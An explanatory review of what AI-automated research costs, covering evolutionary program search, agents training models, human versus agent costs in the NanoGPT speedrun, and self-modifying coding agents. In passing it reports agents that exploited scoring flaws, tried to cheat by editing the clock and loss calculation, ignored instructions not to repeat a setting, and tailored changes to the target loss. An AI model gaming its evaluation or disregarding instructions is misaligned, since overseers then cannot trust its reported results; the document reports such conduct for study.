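A simpler approach is to ask a model for many independent programs and keep the best. Gideoni and colleagues gave this method and ShinkaEvolve $20 each on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Independent sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four. A slightly more elaborate method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so chance could have affected some of these results.

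Comparisons that allow each method the same number of programs favour evolution, because its prompts include earlier code and so use more tokens. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) estimate that such comparisons give evolution about six times the budget. They reanalysed 600 runs, comparing methods at equal numbers of tokens and excluding programs that exploited flaws in the scoring. Evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method, and 23–28% in the other three, all on one task.

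*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a contrary result from a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Evolution kept finding better programs, while repeated prompting gained little after its first few proposals. But the methods were matched on proposals rather than tokens, so evolution probably used more computation.

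If evolution does no better than independent sampling, the loop gains little from its earlier trials, and its costs should rise about as steeply as they would with independent sampling. Equal scores can also mean that every method has reached the same limit. On one of the nine problems, an uncertainty inequality, all the methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to search a wider class of functions. With the same $20 budget, each method they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

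Starting again can also be better than continuing a run. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of fresh starts and the length of each run. On one task, the best length was well below the usual one, so the money spent on extra iterations would have been better spent on fresh starts. On another, the method that looked worst with one start was the best with 40.

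### Agents that run whole experiments

Some agents now run complete machine-learning experiments. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could improve a 35-billion-parameter language model by choosing its training data. The agents could change a few approved training settings, but not the training code or the tests. Each agent worked on six benchmarks, with up to 16 hours and $500 of training and sampling per benchmark. The 24 runs had a median of 4.5 usable attempts, and in 14 runs a later attempt beat the first.

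Twenty-three runs continued after reaching their best score. Of these, 18 ended on a lower score and 5 matched the peak. None could have ended higher, because the best score is by definition the highest in the run. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Meng and colleagues' interpretation that agents often fail to learn from feedback.

Spending after the peak is more informative. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the target model's score from 4.5% to 7.9% for $75, then spent another $82 without improving it further. GPT-5.6 Terra reached its peak of 14.6% after $90, then spent another $97. Both runs are consistent with a rising cost per gain, but the scores are noisy. Across three of the benchmarks, re-testing the chosen models changed their scores by an average of 3.9 points, more than Sonnet's entire gain.

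In one run, Sonnet's first eight attempts scored below 15% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and a later one reached 55%. Anyone who stopped the run after five or six poor results would have missed this jump. However, the model scored 30% before any of this training, so a large part of the jump only repaired damage that earlier attempts had done.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, an agent running on Kimi K2.6 tried to improve another copy of that model. Seven attempts cost about $739 and raised the score from 8% to 22%, which was still below the untrained copy's 33%, so it would be a similar mistake to read the rise as steady progress. The agent had designed the best attempt to change the model as little as possible.

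### Does more spending buy better results?

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents four hours on one GPU to improve the training method of each of ten research projects. They then ran each agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a test that the agent couldn't run. On their scale, 0.1 means no better than the original code and 1.0 is the best possible. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and 124 scored below 0.1.

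The systems that spent the most did not do the best. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 0.250, at a median cost of $181 for all ten projects. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $434 and scored 0.191, while Kimi K3 cost $30 and scored 0.174. *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of six agents on 18 research tasks, also found no significant link between computing cost and final performance. In that comparison, a simple agent that always edited its best version did nearly as well as the best agent that explored several branches.

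Within one family of models, higher spending did go with higher scores. The table averages Chi and colleagues' results for three GPT-5.6 models at each reasoning setting, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The last column leaves out one project, in which a small model learns to solve Sokoban puzzles.

| Reasoning setting | Cost of ten projects | Average score | Average without Sokoban |
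|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | 0.094 | 0.097 |
| Low | $126 | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Medium | $174 | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| High | $233 | 0.161 | 0.137 |
| Extra high | $287 | 0.162 | 0.154 |
| Maximum | $360 | 0.204 | 0.153 |

Without Sokoban, the first $54 of extra spending raised the average by 0.048, and the next $186 raised it by only 0.008. With Sokoban included, the average rises at every step, but the last increase comes entirely from that project, where two of the three models got an almost perfect score at the maximum setting. Whether returns seem to diminish therefore depends on one rare success. Some of the early improvement also came from more attempts producing a usable model, since most of those that produced none were at the two lowest settings.

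The agents with perfect Sokoban scores had replaced the project's reinforcement learning with training on solved puzzles. The 122 submissions that changed how a model learns, as these did, averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141 that changed only things like training time and numerical settings. Leaving out Sokoban narrows the gap to 0.182 against 0.128. The stronger systems also tried such changes more often, so their skill may explain part of the difference.

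One agent had to combine 72 versions of an image model, and testing each combination took about 190 seconds. Before searching, it cut this to 0.38 seconds by keeping all the weights and test images in GPU memory. It could then run 500 trials in the time of one, so the acceptance rate could fall by a factor of 500 before the testing time per accepted change rose above its original level.

### What do wasted trials cost?

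Wasted trials matter most when each one is expensive. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects that used Karpathy's loop over twelve weeks to improve Amazon's book recommendations. One project predicted what customers would buy next, and each trial took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs and cost hundreds of dollars. The other sorted books into groups, and each trial took less than an hour on one GPU and cost about 1/760 as much.

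Technical failures, such as running out of memory, ruined about 11 of the 60 or so expensive trials (18%) and wasted about 100 to 200 hours of machine time. In the cheaper project, about 35% of more than 150 trials were wasted on failures, repeats and insignificant changes. The agent tried training for 100 passes through the data at least six times, despite instructions not to try it again because it didn't work.

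If a wasted trial costs as much as a useful one, wasting 18% of trials raises the search cost of each accepted change by 22%, and wasting 35% raises it by 54%. Waste makes this cost rise during a run only if the wasted share grows.

Better memory might prevent some repeats. *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026) compared agents that could carry lessons from one machine-learning task to another with agents that couldn't. In a preliminary test with 40 attempts per task, memory helped on four of six tasks, made almost no difference on one and hurt on one.

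In an Amazon project on book recommendations, progress stalled several times and resumed after the team changed how its agents searched for improvements. The score was how often a customer's next purchase was among six recommended books. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four weeks. An agent that could change only settings and architecture reached 3.73%, and one that could rewrite the whole training script stalled at 4.17%. The score rose to 5.48% after the team added an agent to check the code before each run, and to 6.90% after it added another to suggest a new direction whenever progress stopped. That agent's most useful suggestion was to change the input data instead of the model, which raised the score by half a percentage point within three trials.

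The team made these changes one after another, so some of the gains may have come from the extra trials alone. The 6.90% was also the best result from 11 test dates, and the average was 6.18%. Even so, both stalls came well before the project ran out of improvements.

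## What does one more per cent cost people and agents in the NanoGPT speedrun?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Both people and AI agents have worked on it, so it allows a rough comparison of the resources each needs for a gain. Contestants train the model from scratch on eight H100 GPUs until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. The hardware, the source of the text and the target stay the same, but contestants can change almost everything else, including the architecture, the optimiser and the GPU code. A new version of the training script sets a record if it beats the best time so far, so every record is an accepted change.

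Karpathy's 2024 code took the equivalent of 45 minutes to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Contestants cut that to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 81 seconds by the spring of 2026. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds. Prime Intellect's agents worked on a separate track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds.

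### Where did the ideas come from?

In April 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified the first 77 records with help from Claude Code. Together, those records had made training 31 times as fast. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, imports accounted for about 55% of the speedup and inventions for about 14%.

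Most of the ideas were not very deep either. Those that METR rated shallow or moderate made training about 21 times faster, while the deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. Record 12, for example, made training 30% faster mainly by switching to a newly released PyTorch feature. The clearest breakthrough was record 3, the Muon optimiser, which AI companies later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records were inventions.

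Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the four deep, but that is too small a sample to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The number of failed attempts before these four records is unknown, as is the amount of computing used.

### What did people pay?

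In July 2026, METR estimated how much labour the records had taken. It interviewed two prolific contributors and asked them about six records in detail.

| Record | Reduction in time | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

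Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For record 58, the contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days at Christmas, and nearly all of them failed. Record 43, however, was a one-line change from an existing paper and worked after about two attempts.

For the other records, METR had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code changes, discussions and timing logs and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. On the six records in the table, they came to 37% less than the contributors' own figures. For record 46, for example, the model estimated about 7 hours, while the contributor remembered 40. To correct for this gap, METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58, which gives 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

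The correction is uncertain because it is based on only six records. METR's 95% interval for the factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the cost between about $1,600 and $3,900 per 1%.

By this method, people had put about 1,650 hours into the contest by April 2026, worth about $250,000. About $50,000 of that went into the work up to record 19, at about $200 per 1%. After that, each 1% cost about $2,500.

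Much of the twelvefold rise in cost comes from what METR could count. The early contestants were mostly applying techniques that other researchers had spent years developing, and the $200 excludes that earlier work. METR estimates that an imported change took about 2 hours of work per 1% and an invented one about eight times as much. Costs would therefore have risen as ready-made ideas became scarcer, even if inventing new ones had never become harder.

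The $2,500 also excludes time spent thinking and talking about ideas. One of the two contributors reported about 500 hours of this over a year, across 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, compared with the average of 24 that METR counted for the six records in the table, so including it would roughly double the cost.

Ten of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the speedup, which METR takes as some evidence that it did not miss a large group of important contributors. But the 38 don't include people who tried and never set a record. Even those who succeed can fail many times first. In *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), three Yale students describe dozens of failed experiments before they cut the record by 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%.

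### Why didn't the cost keep rising?

After record 19, METR found no upward trend in the labour needed for a 1% gain, which was about the same when training ran for three minutes as when it ran for a minute and a half. This puts β, the growth equation's measure of rising difficulty, close to 0. For computer chips, β is well above 0.

The cost of a one per cent gain depends on the gain per record and the hours spent on each record, and there is good evidence only for the gain. Brunborg lists the time before and after every record since January 2025. After adjusting for two changes in how the organisers measured time, the average gain was 1.3% for records 20 to 50 and 1.4% for records 51 to 82. The gains weren't shrinking, so any rise in the cost of a one per cent gain must have come from more hours per record.

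The hours are much less certain. The language model's estimates average 13 hours and vary by about 8 hours either side. Even if β were 0.5, the later half of the records would have taken only about 2 hours longer on average than the earlier half, a difference that chance could easily hide. But METR told the model that later records involve more complicated code, which should have raised its later estimates, and the estimates still show no trend. The interviews don't show a rise either, though they cover only six records, chosen for variety, so they aren't conclusive.

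METR itself calls the conclusion very weak and doubts that the cost would stay flat over a wider range. The data probably don't justify a β of exactly 0, but they make a β of 1 or more look unlikely for this stretch of the contest, unless the uncounted work grew a great deal.

The two contributors said the cost stayed flat because their tools and intuition improved roughly as fast as the remaining ideas became harder to find. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a contestant who still had the skills and tools of January 2025 might well have faced rising costs.

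The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR's estimate of the labour needed for each 1% improvement shows no spike during the stall, so progress most likely stalled because people were doing less work on the contest.

Two much larger improvements followed METR's estimate. One bundle of changes cut the record from 67.6 seconds to 39.9, and Brunborg's method cut it to 6.7. Brunborg used the machine's mostly idle CPUs to build a table of the words that tend to follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On a log scale, this change reduced the record time more than all the other records since the start of 2025 combined.

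At $2,500 per 1%, people would have needed about $450,000, or some 3,000 hours, to get the same reduction in small steps. Brunborg almost certainly spent far less. Part of the gain came from using the CPUs and a large amount of text that the model never trains on, both of which earlier contestants had left unused, so the gain may not carry over to training runs in general. Still, a forecast based on METR's steady rate would have missed it.

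### What did the agents pay?

In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that agents given the script of one record struggled to reproduce the next known record, even with detailed hints.

METR's 2026 test was harder because the agents had to find improvements themselves. Six models started from record 78 (85.56 seconds), and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. They had continuous access to 32 H100s and could run experiments in parallel.

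METR chose such a late starting point because in earlier runs, which started from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 applied later records from its training data. This would have made the agents' costs look far too low. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none could describe any. METR also moved the clock and the loss calculation into files the agents couldn't edit, after some agents tried to cheat in earlier versions.

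METR re-ran every apparent improvement at least 40 times to filter out lucky results. The re-runs showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had improved nothing. By the agents' own scores, the separate changes add up to about 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.7% for GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. After the re-runs, those totals fell to about 1.5% and 1%.

Each agent's total improvement was roughly the size of one typical human record. If both runs used the full $10,000, the average cost per 1% improvement was about $6,700 for Opus 4.8 and $10,000 for GPT-5.5, compared with $2,500 for people. This slightly overstates the gap, because the agents' costs include GPUs and the human figure doesn't. Including computing would add perhaps 5–15% to the human cost, since the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on it across all their records.

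Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks the agents wasted many of them. The agents always had 32 GPUs available, so they had little reason to economise. The human contributors, one of whom told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," mostly worked on a single GPU and moved to eight only for final tests.

### At what budget do people become cheaper?

The agents started better than their averages over $10,000 of spending suggest. METR summarises each run by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent's gain equals what people would get for the same money. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. With the human cost set at $2,500 per 1%, the horizon was $0 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 and between $600 and $3,300 for the other four models.

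METR also calculated the horizons of the two strongest models assuming a lower and a higher human cost. Each horizon gives one point on the agent's cost curve. For example, if people pay $2,500 per 1% and the agent matches their gain when each has spent $3,300, the agent must have gained 1.32% for that amount. The table also lists these implied gains.

| Assumed human cost per 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain by then | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain by then |
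|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

A tenfold increase in the human cost raises the horizon 120-fold for Opus 4.8 and about 60-fold for GPT-5.5. The human cost also affects which model looks better, since GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead in the first row and behind in the other two.

The implied gains show that the agents' marginal costs rose steeply. Between the first two rows, Opus 4.8's gains cost about $2,650 per 1%, close to the human rate. After $3,300, it gained only about another 0.12%. The $14,400 exceeds the run's budget, so METR presumably assumed that the gain stayed the same after the money ran out. Even if we count only the $6,700 left in the budget after the first $3,300, the additional gain cost more than $50,000 per 1%. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing after its first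 $2,300.

METR describes the newer models' curves as roughly log-linear into the thousands of dollars, meaning each doubling of spending adds about the same gain. Between the first two rows, Opus 4.8 gained about 0.25% per doubling. At that rate it would have gained another 0.4% by $10,000, but it gained less, so its progress slowed more than a log-linear curve predicts.

Cheaper experiments wouldn't change the horizon much. METR expects a less wasteful set-up to make each gain cheaper but not to raise the maximum gain. If Opus 4.8 can't gain more than 1.44%, which would cost people $3,600 to achieve, then its horizon can't exceed $3,600 even if its experiments are free.

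A careful buyer would also stop using the agent well before the horizon, once its next 1% costs more than a person's. On a log-linear curve through the first two points, Opus 4.8 reaches that threshold after about $900 of spending. By then it has found gains of about 0.85%, which would have cost about $2,100 with human labour, so the agent saves around $1,200. That saving is small compared with the $250,000 of labour already put into the contest.

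The agents stalled even though many improvements remained. Contestants starting from the same record 78 cut the time by another 21% over the next 13 records, before the two big jumps. METR interprets the stall to mean that agents can make only some kinds of improvement and quickly run out of them.

### What would the maintainer accept?

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review ten changes, five from each of the two best runs. The maintainer would have merged seven, but considered only three of them good optimisations and the other four less general.

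The best change came from GPT-5.5, which studied the timing of its training steps and rewrote the CPU data-loading code. The maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the batch. Opus 4.8's biggest validated gain came from giving the last stage of training a larger share of the steps, which let training reach the target about 60 steps sooner.

Two of the three rejected changes were tailored too closely to the target loss. Opus 4.8 extended training past its planned end until the loss reached the target, and GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The third rejected change had no effect on speed. The agents spent most of their effort adjusting numerical settings, which the maintainer described as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, largely different combinations of the same few settings.

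METR estimates that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be mergeable. That leaves gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%, which on a $10,000 budget cost about $11,000 and $20,000 per 1%. These figures are fairer to compare with the human cost of $2,500 per 1%, because every human gain in METR's data had already passed the maintainer's review.

### Have newer models done better?

The closest evidence on newer models comes from the track that counts training steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models, each on eight H200 GPUs without internet access. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, far behind the best human result of 2,600, so they could make much easier gains than METR's agents could.

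Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives each model's best result after 24 hours and at the end of the run. The table uses these results to compare the cost of a 1% gain on the first day and afterwards. Gains are logarithmic, and the cost includes all eight GPUs for the whole time but excludes model calls.

| Model | Steps after one day | Final steps | Length of run (days) | GPU-hours per 1%, first day | GPU-hours per 1%, afterwards |
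|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 22 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 25 | 87 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 37 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 56 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 48 | 260 |

The GPU-hours needed for each 1% gain rose for all five models. The increase is partly an artefact, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the one that was ahead after a day. If we count three runs for Fable 5's first day, its early gains took about 65 GPU-hours per 1%, and the later rise is a little over twofold instead of sevenfold.

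A better model clearly made the same progress with less time and compute. Fable 5 got further in one day than Opus 4.8 did in three. It beat the 2,930 steps that Prime Intellect's agents had reached in May by a wide margin, and its run used about 1,700 GPU-hours, compared with 14,000 for all of the May sessions. But each further gain still took Fable 5 more compute as the run went on, and it finished behind the human record.

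Some of these easy gains may come from existing methods, as the early human ones did. According to Prime Intellect, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked all resembled published ones. A newer model may also have seen more of the contest's history in training. The May agents could read other contestants' work and relied on it heavily. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that neither agent improved on the baseline when the rules required every idea to be new.

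METR's estimate of human costs covers only the timed track, so these runs don't give an expenditure horizon for Fable 5 or Opus 5. They do suggest why the stronger models kept going for longer. Almost all the models had similar ideas, but the weaker ones often dropped an idea after a single unlucky run or a bug they had introduced themselves. The stronger ones repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the script had changed. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. One late return to an old idea saved it 31 steps, or about 1%.

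## Does the cost fall when the loop improves its own searcher?

The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun improved a training script for a small model, and nothing they found made them better at finding the next change. Stronger models did search better, but they came from AI companies, not from the loop. A self-modifying agent, by contrast, edits its own program, so a change that makes it a better programmer may also make it better at writing the next change. The acceptance rate *a* in the cost formula *c/a + v* could then stay steady, or the cost per trial *c* could fall, even as the easy improvements run out.

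A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the surrounding code with its prompts, tools and rules for using them. Almost all self-modifying agents so far rewrite only the scaffold, so only part of the searcher can improve.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system that most later ones copy or compete with. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests its rewrites on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

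The loop starts with an archive that holds one simple agent. In each iteration it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent then implements it in a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks from SWE-bench, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the strongest candidates attempt another 140. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

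One run of 80 iterations took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50% of its tasks, compared with 20% for the first. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing 80 agents this way would have cost about $28,000, more than the whole run. Some agents must therefore have failed early and skipped the later tasks, but testing probably still used most of the money.

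The gains continued until late in the run. The best agent descends from one created at iteration 56, which scored below its parent, so the final record came in the last 24 iterations. In a comparison run where the original agent wrote every change, gains tapered off quickly after the early iterations. This is fairly direct evidence that an improving searcher can keep making gains after a fixed one has slowed down.

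### What does a percentage point cost?

Later systems differ mainly in how they choose which changes to build on. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), the best agent so far always writes the next version. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), two agents pool their experience before each writes a successor. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) scores an agent by how well its descendants do. In *Self-Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, a language model ranks the proposed changes, and only the most promising ones go through the expensive benchmark.

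In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) dropped the benchmark from the loop. Their system, ELITE, writes seven different changes to the same parent, reads the resulting code and combines the parts that fit together. It then checks only that the new agent runs and follows a few required formats. Ren and colleagues also ran DGM and HGM from the same starting agent with the same model.

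| System | Model | Tasks solved | Cost of run | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, original run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% → 50% | $22,000 | $730 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% → 53% | $7,000 | $190 |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | 20% → 71% | $13,000 | $250 |
| Fast tree search | GPT-5 mini | up about 11 points | $25 | $2 |
| DGM, rerun | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% → 86.7% | $45 | $1.70 |
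| HGM | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% → 88.3% | $30 | $1.10 |
| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% → 85.6% | $8 | $0.30 |

Most of the drop in cost has little to do with self-improvement. DGM appears twice, and its run cost fell about 500-fold from the original run to the rerun. The rerun used a much cheaper model, which cut the cost of one attempt at one task from nearly $6 to about 6 cents, and it also made fewer attempts. The first four rows use SWE-bench Verified, while the last three use the newer SWE-bench Pro.

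The last three rows are comparable. ELITE gained almost as much as DGM for less than a fifth of the money. But DGM and HGM selected agents by their scores on the same 60 tasks used for the final figures, so some of their gains may be specific to those tasks. On two other benchmarks, DGM's agents lost an average of one point, while HGM's gained one and ELITE's gained seven. Each point gained on those benchmarks cost $30 with HGM and about $1.10 with ELITE, while DGM produced no average gain. The gap was narrower with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, with average gains of three points for DGM, seven for HGM and ten for ELITE on the other benchmarks.

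One variant of ELITE supports this explanation. In each round, it tested all seven changes on SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best. In a single run, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7%, but it scored 62% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, slightly below the starting agent's 64%.

Marginal cost can also be roughly estimated for two of the systems. Robeyns and colleagues' agent improved from 17% to 38% in its first four iterations and reached 53% after ten more. If every iteration cost the same, each percentage point cost about $90 over the first four iterations and $310 over the next ten. The size of this cost increase is uncertain because scores on 50 tasks can easily vary by seven points by chance, and the agent scored only 27% at iteration 13.

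In one ELITE run, the first accepted update raised the score from 60% to 81.7%, and the four later ones together added 5 points, or three tasks. But in a run with Claude Opus 5.5 and a better starting agent, the first update added less than 2 points, the next two added nearly 7, and the last three added about 3. A large first gain followed by small ones is therefore common but not universal, and it may depend on whether the first agent has obvious faults.

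### Better programmers or better improvers?

To find out whether an agent has become better at improving agents, researchers have to let the old and new agents run the same search, with the same budget, and compare what they find. A rising benchmark score doesn't show this kind of improvement. DGM's comparison with a fixed searcher comes close to this test.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), from the company Weco, reports a more demanding test. In Weco's two-loop system, AIDE², an inner-loop agent improves code on AI research tasks, and an outer-loop agent rewrites the first agent to make its research more efficient. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder to tune an agent to the test.

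The outer loop repeatedly found better research agents, and Weco then had one of them run the outer loop. It kept producing accepted improvements, but Weco couldn't tell whether it ran the loop better than the strong agent it replaced, because noise from both loops added up and more runs would have cost too much. Each measurement of a searcher takes an entire search, so the confirmation cost *v* is far higher for a better searcher than for a better program.

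The clearest positive result comes from work that lets agents change more of the process. In DGM, people wrote the step that decides what to improve next, and the agent couldn't edit it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent edit that step. They evolved agents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then used them to produce agents that grade answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred agents did this well, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that writes improvements, not the part that performs tasks. The part that writes improvements had acquired a lasting memory and a way to track the results of earlier versions, which help on any subject.

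On programming tasks, however, making that step editable produced gains only comparable to DGM's. *Hyperagents* also states that its results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

The other systems provide weaker evidence. Robeyns and colleagues found that a poor early idea often lowered the quality of later ones, although they had hoped that gains would compound. A searcher that edits itself can therefore also get worse. Weng and colleagues planted bugs in agents, and their method repaired them in 1.4 iterations on average, compared with 5 for DGM. But each faulty agent could learn from a working relative, which makes the repair much easier. Ren and colleagues tested seven variants of ELITE, but none had the original agent write every change, so the results don't show whether gains came from a better searcher or from an accumulation of useful edits.

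In all these systems, people still control the outermost rules. DGM can't change how it picks parents or what goes into the archive, and even in *Hyperagents* the main experiments keep the model, tasks, scoring and choice of parents fixed. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, found the same reliance on fixed, human-designed loops across earlier systems and argued that it limits how far they can adapt. *SelfSearch* (2026) slightly reduces this reliance by giving each new agent the records of earlier self-modifications to guide its next changes, instead of benchmark results.

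The frozen model is probably the tighter limit. Robeyns and colleagues also tried their loop on hard mathematics and science questions that the model o3-mini already answered well. Scores barely improved, and in many runs the agent passed the question to o3-mini.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty model an agent that can reach only some of the available improvements. They represent ideas as apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones. A person is slower but can reach them all.

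Let *s* be the share of ideas within the agent's reach. Let *H* and *M* be the amounts spent on people and on the machine, and *h* and *m* the rates at which each finds the remaining ideas it can reach. Then:

**share of ideas remaining = s × e^(−hH − mM) + (1 − s) × e^(−hH)**

The first term covers ideas that both the agent and people can find, and the second covers ideas that only people can find. Spending on the agent shrinks only the first term, so the agent alone always leaves at least 1 − *s*.

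The best plan is to spend on the agent first and switch to people once the next dollar finds as many ideas either way. That happens when spending on the agent reaches:

**M = (1/m) × ln[s(m − h) / ((1 − s)h)]**

If *sm* is less than *h*, the agent isn't worth using at all.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the ideas. For each $1,000 spent, people find about 1% of the remaining ideas, and the agent finds about 10% of the remaining ideas within its reach. The formula gives $10,000 × ln 6, or about $17,900. At that level of spending, the agent has found five-sixths of the ideas it can reach, or a third of all the ideas. People would have needed about $40,500 to find as many.

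| Total spending | Found by people alone | Found by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $17,900 | 16% | 33% |
| $35,800 | 30% | 39% |
| $50,700 | 40% | 40% |
| $100,000 | 63% | 40% |

Running the agent a second time for another $17,900 adds less than 6 points, a sixth of what the first run added, because it searches the same 40% of ideas and the first run already found most of them. People's returns diminish too, but much more slowly, since they still find 1% of all remaining ideas for each $1,000 spent.

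People catch up with the agent once each has spent about $50,700. This is the agent's expenditure horizon, as METR defines it, and it is nearly three times the $17,900 at which a buyer should switch from the agent to people. The horizon also depends on who has already worked on the problem. After the agent has spent the first $17,900, only a tenth of the remaining ideas are within its reach. It finds those ten times as fast as people do, so its speed only offsets its narrower reach, and a new run of the same agent has a horizon of zero. Cunningham and Shetty make the same point about labour, arguing that one agent may do as much as one person does in a week, but two agents don't do as much as two people. They put the value of agents' contributions in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, and they call the evidence loose.

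METR's NanoGPT results fit this picture fairly well, since the agents stalled while people still found much more.

### When would the jumps grow?

Continuing the example, suppose a new model can reach 50% of the original ideas and people have done nothing in the meantime. The new model can find the tenth of the original ideas that the old model couldn't reach, plus those the old model could reach but missed. It is then worth spending about $11,000 on the new model, which finds another 11% of the ideas before people become better value again. Each release therefore brings a jump in progress followed by a stall.

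If the ideas are improvements to AI itself, the number found also affects how high the next model can reach. Cunningham and Shetty assume that each idea beyond a minimum number raises the next model's reach by a fixed amount, *k*. If *k* times the density of ideas just above the current reach is more than 1, each increase in reach is larger than the last, even without further human input.

Suppose one generation's reach rises by 0.1. If *k* times the density is 0.8, the next increases are 0.08 and 0.064, and the total, including the first 0.1, never exceeds 0.5. If it is 1.2, the next increases are 0.12 and 0.144, and they keep growing until ideas become too sparse. Cunningham and Shetty also state the condition in terms of the length of task that agents can complete. Each doubling of that length must let agents improve the next generation by more than one doubling. For AI progress as a whole,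 acceleration also depends on the supply of computing and human labour.

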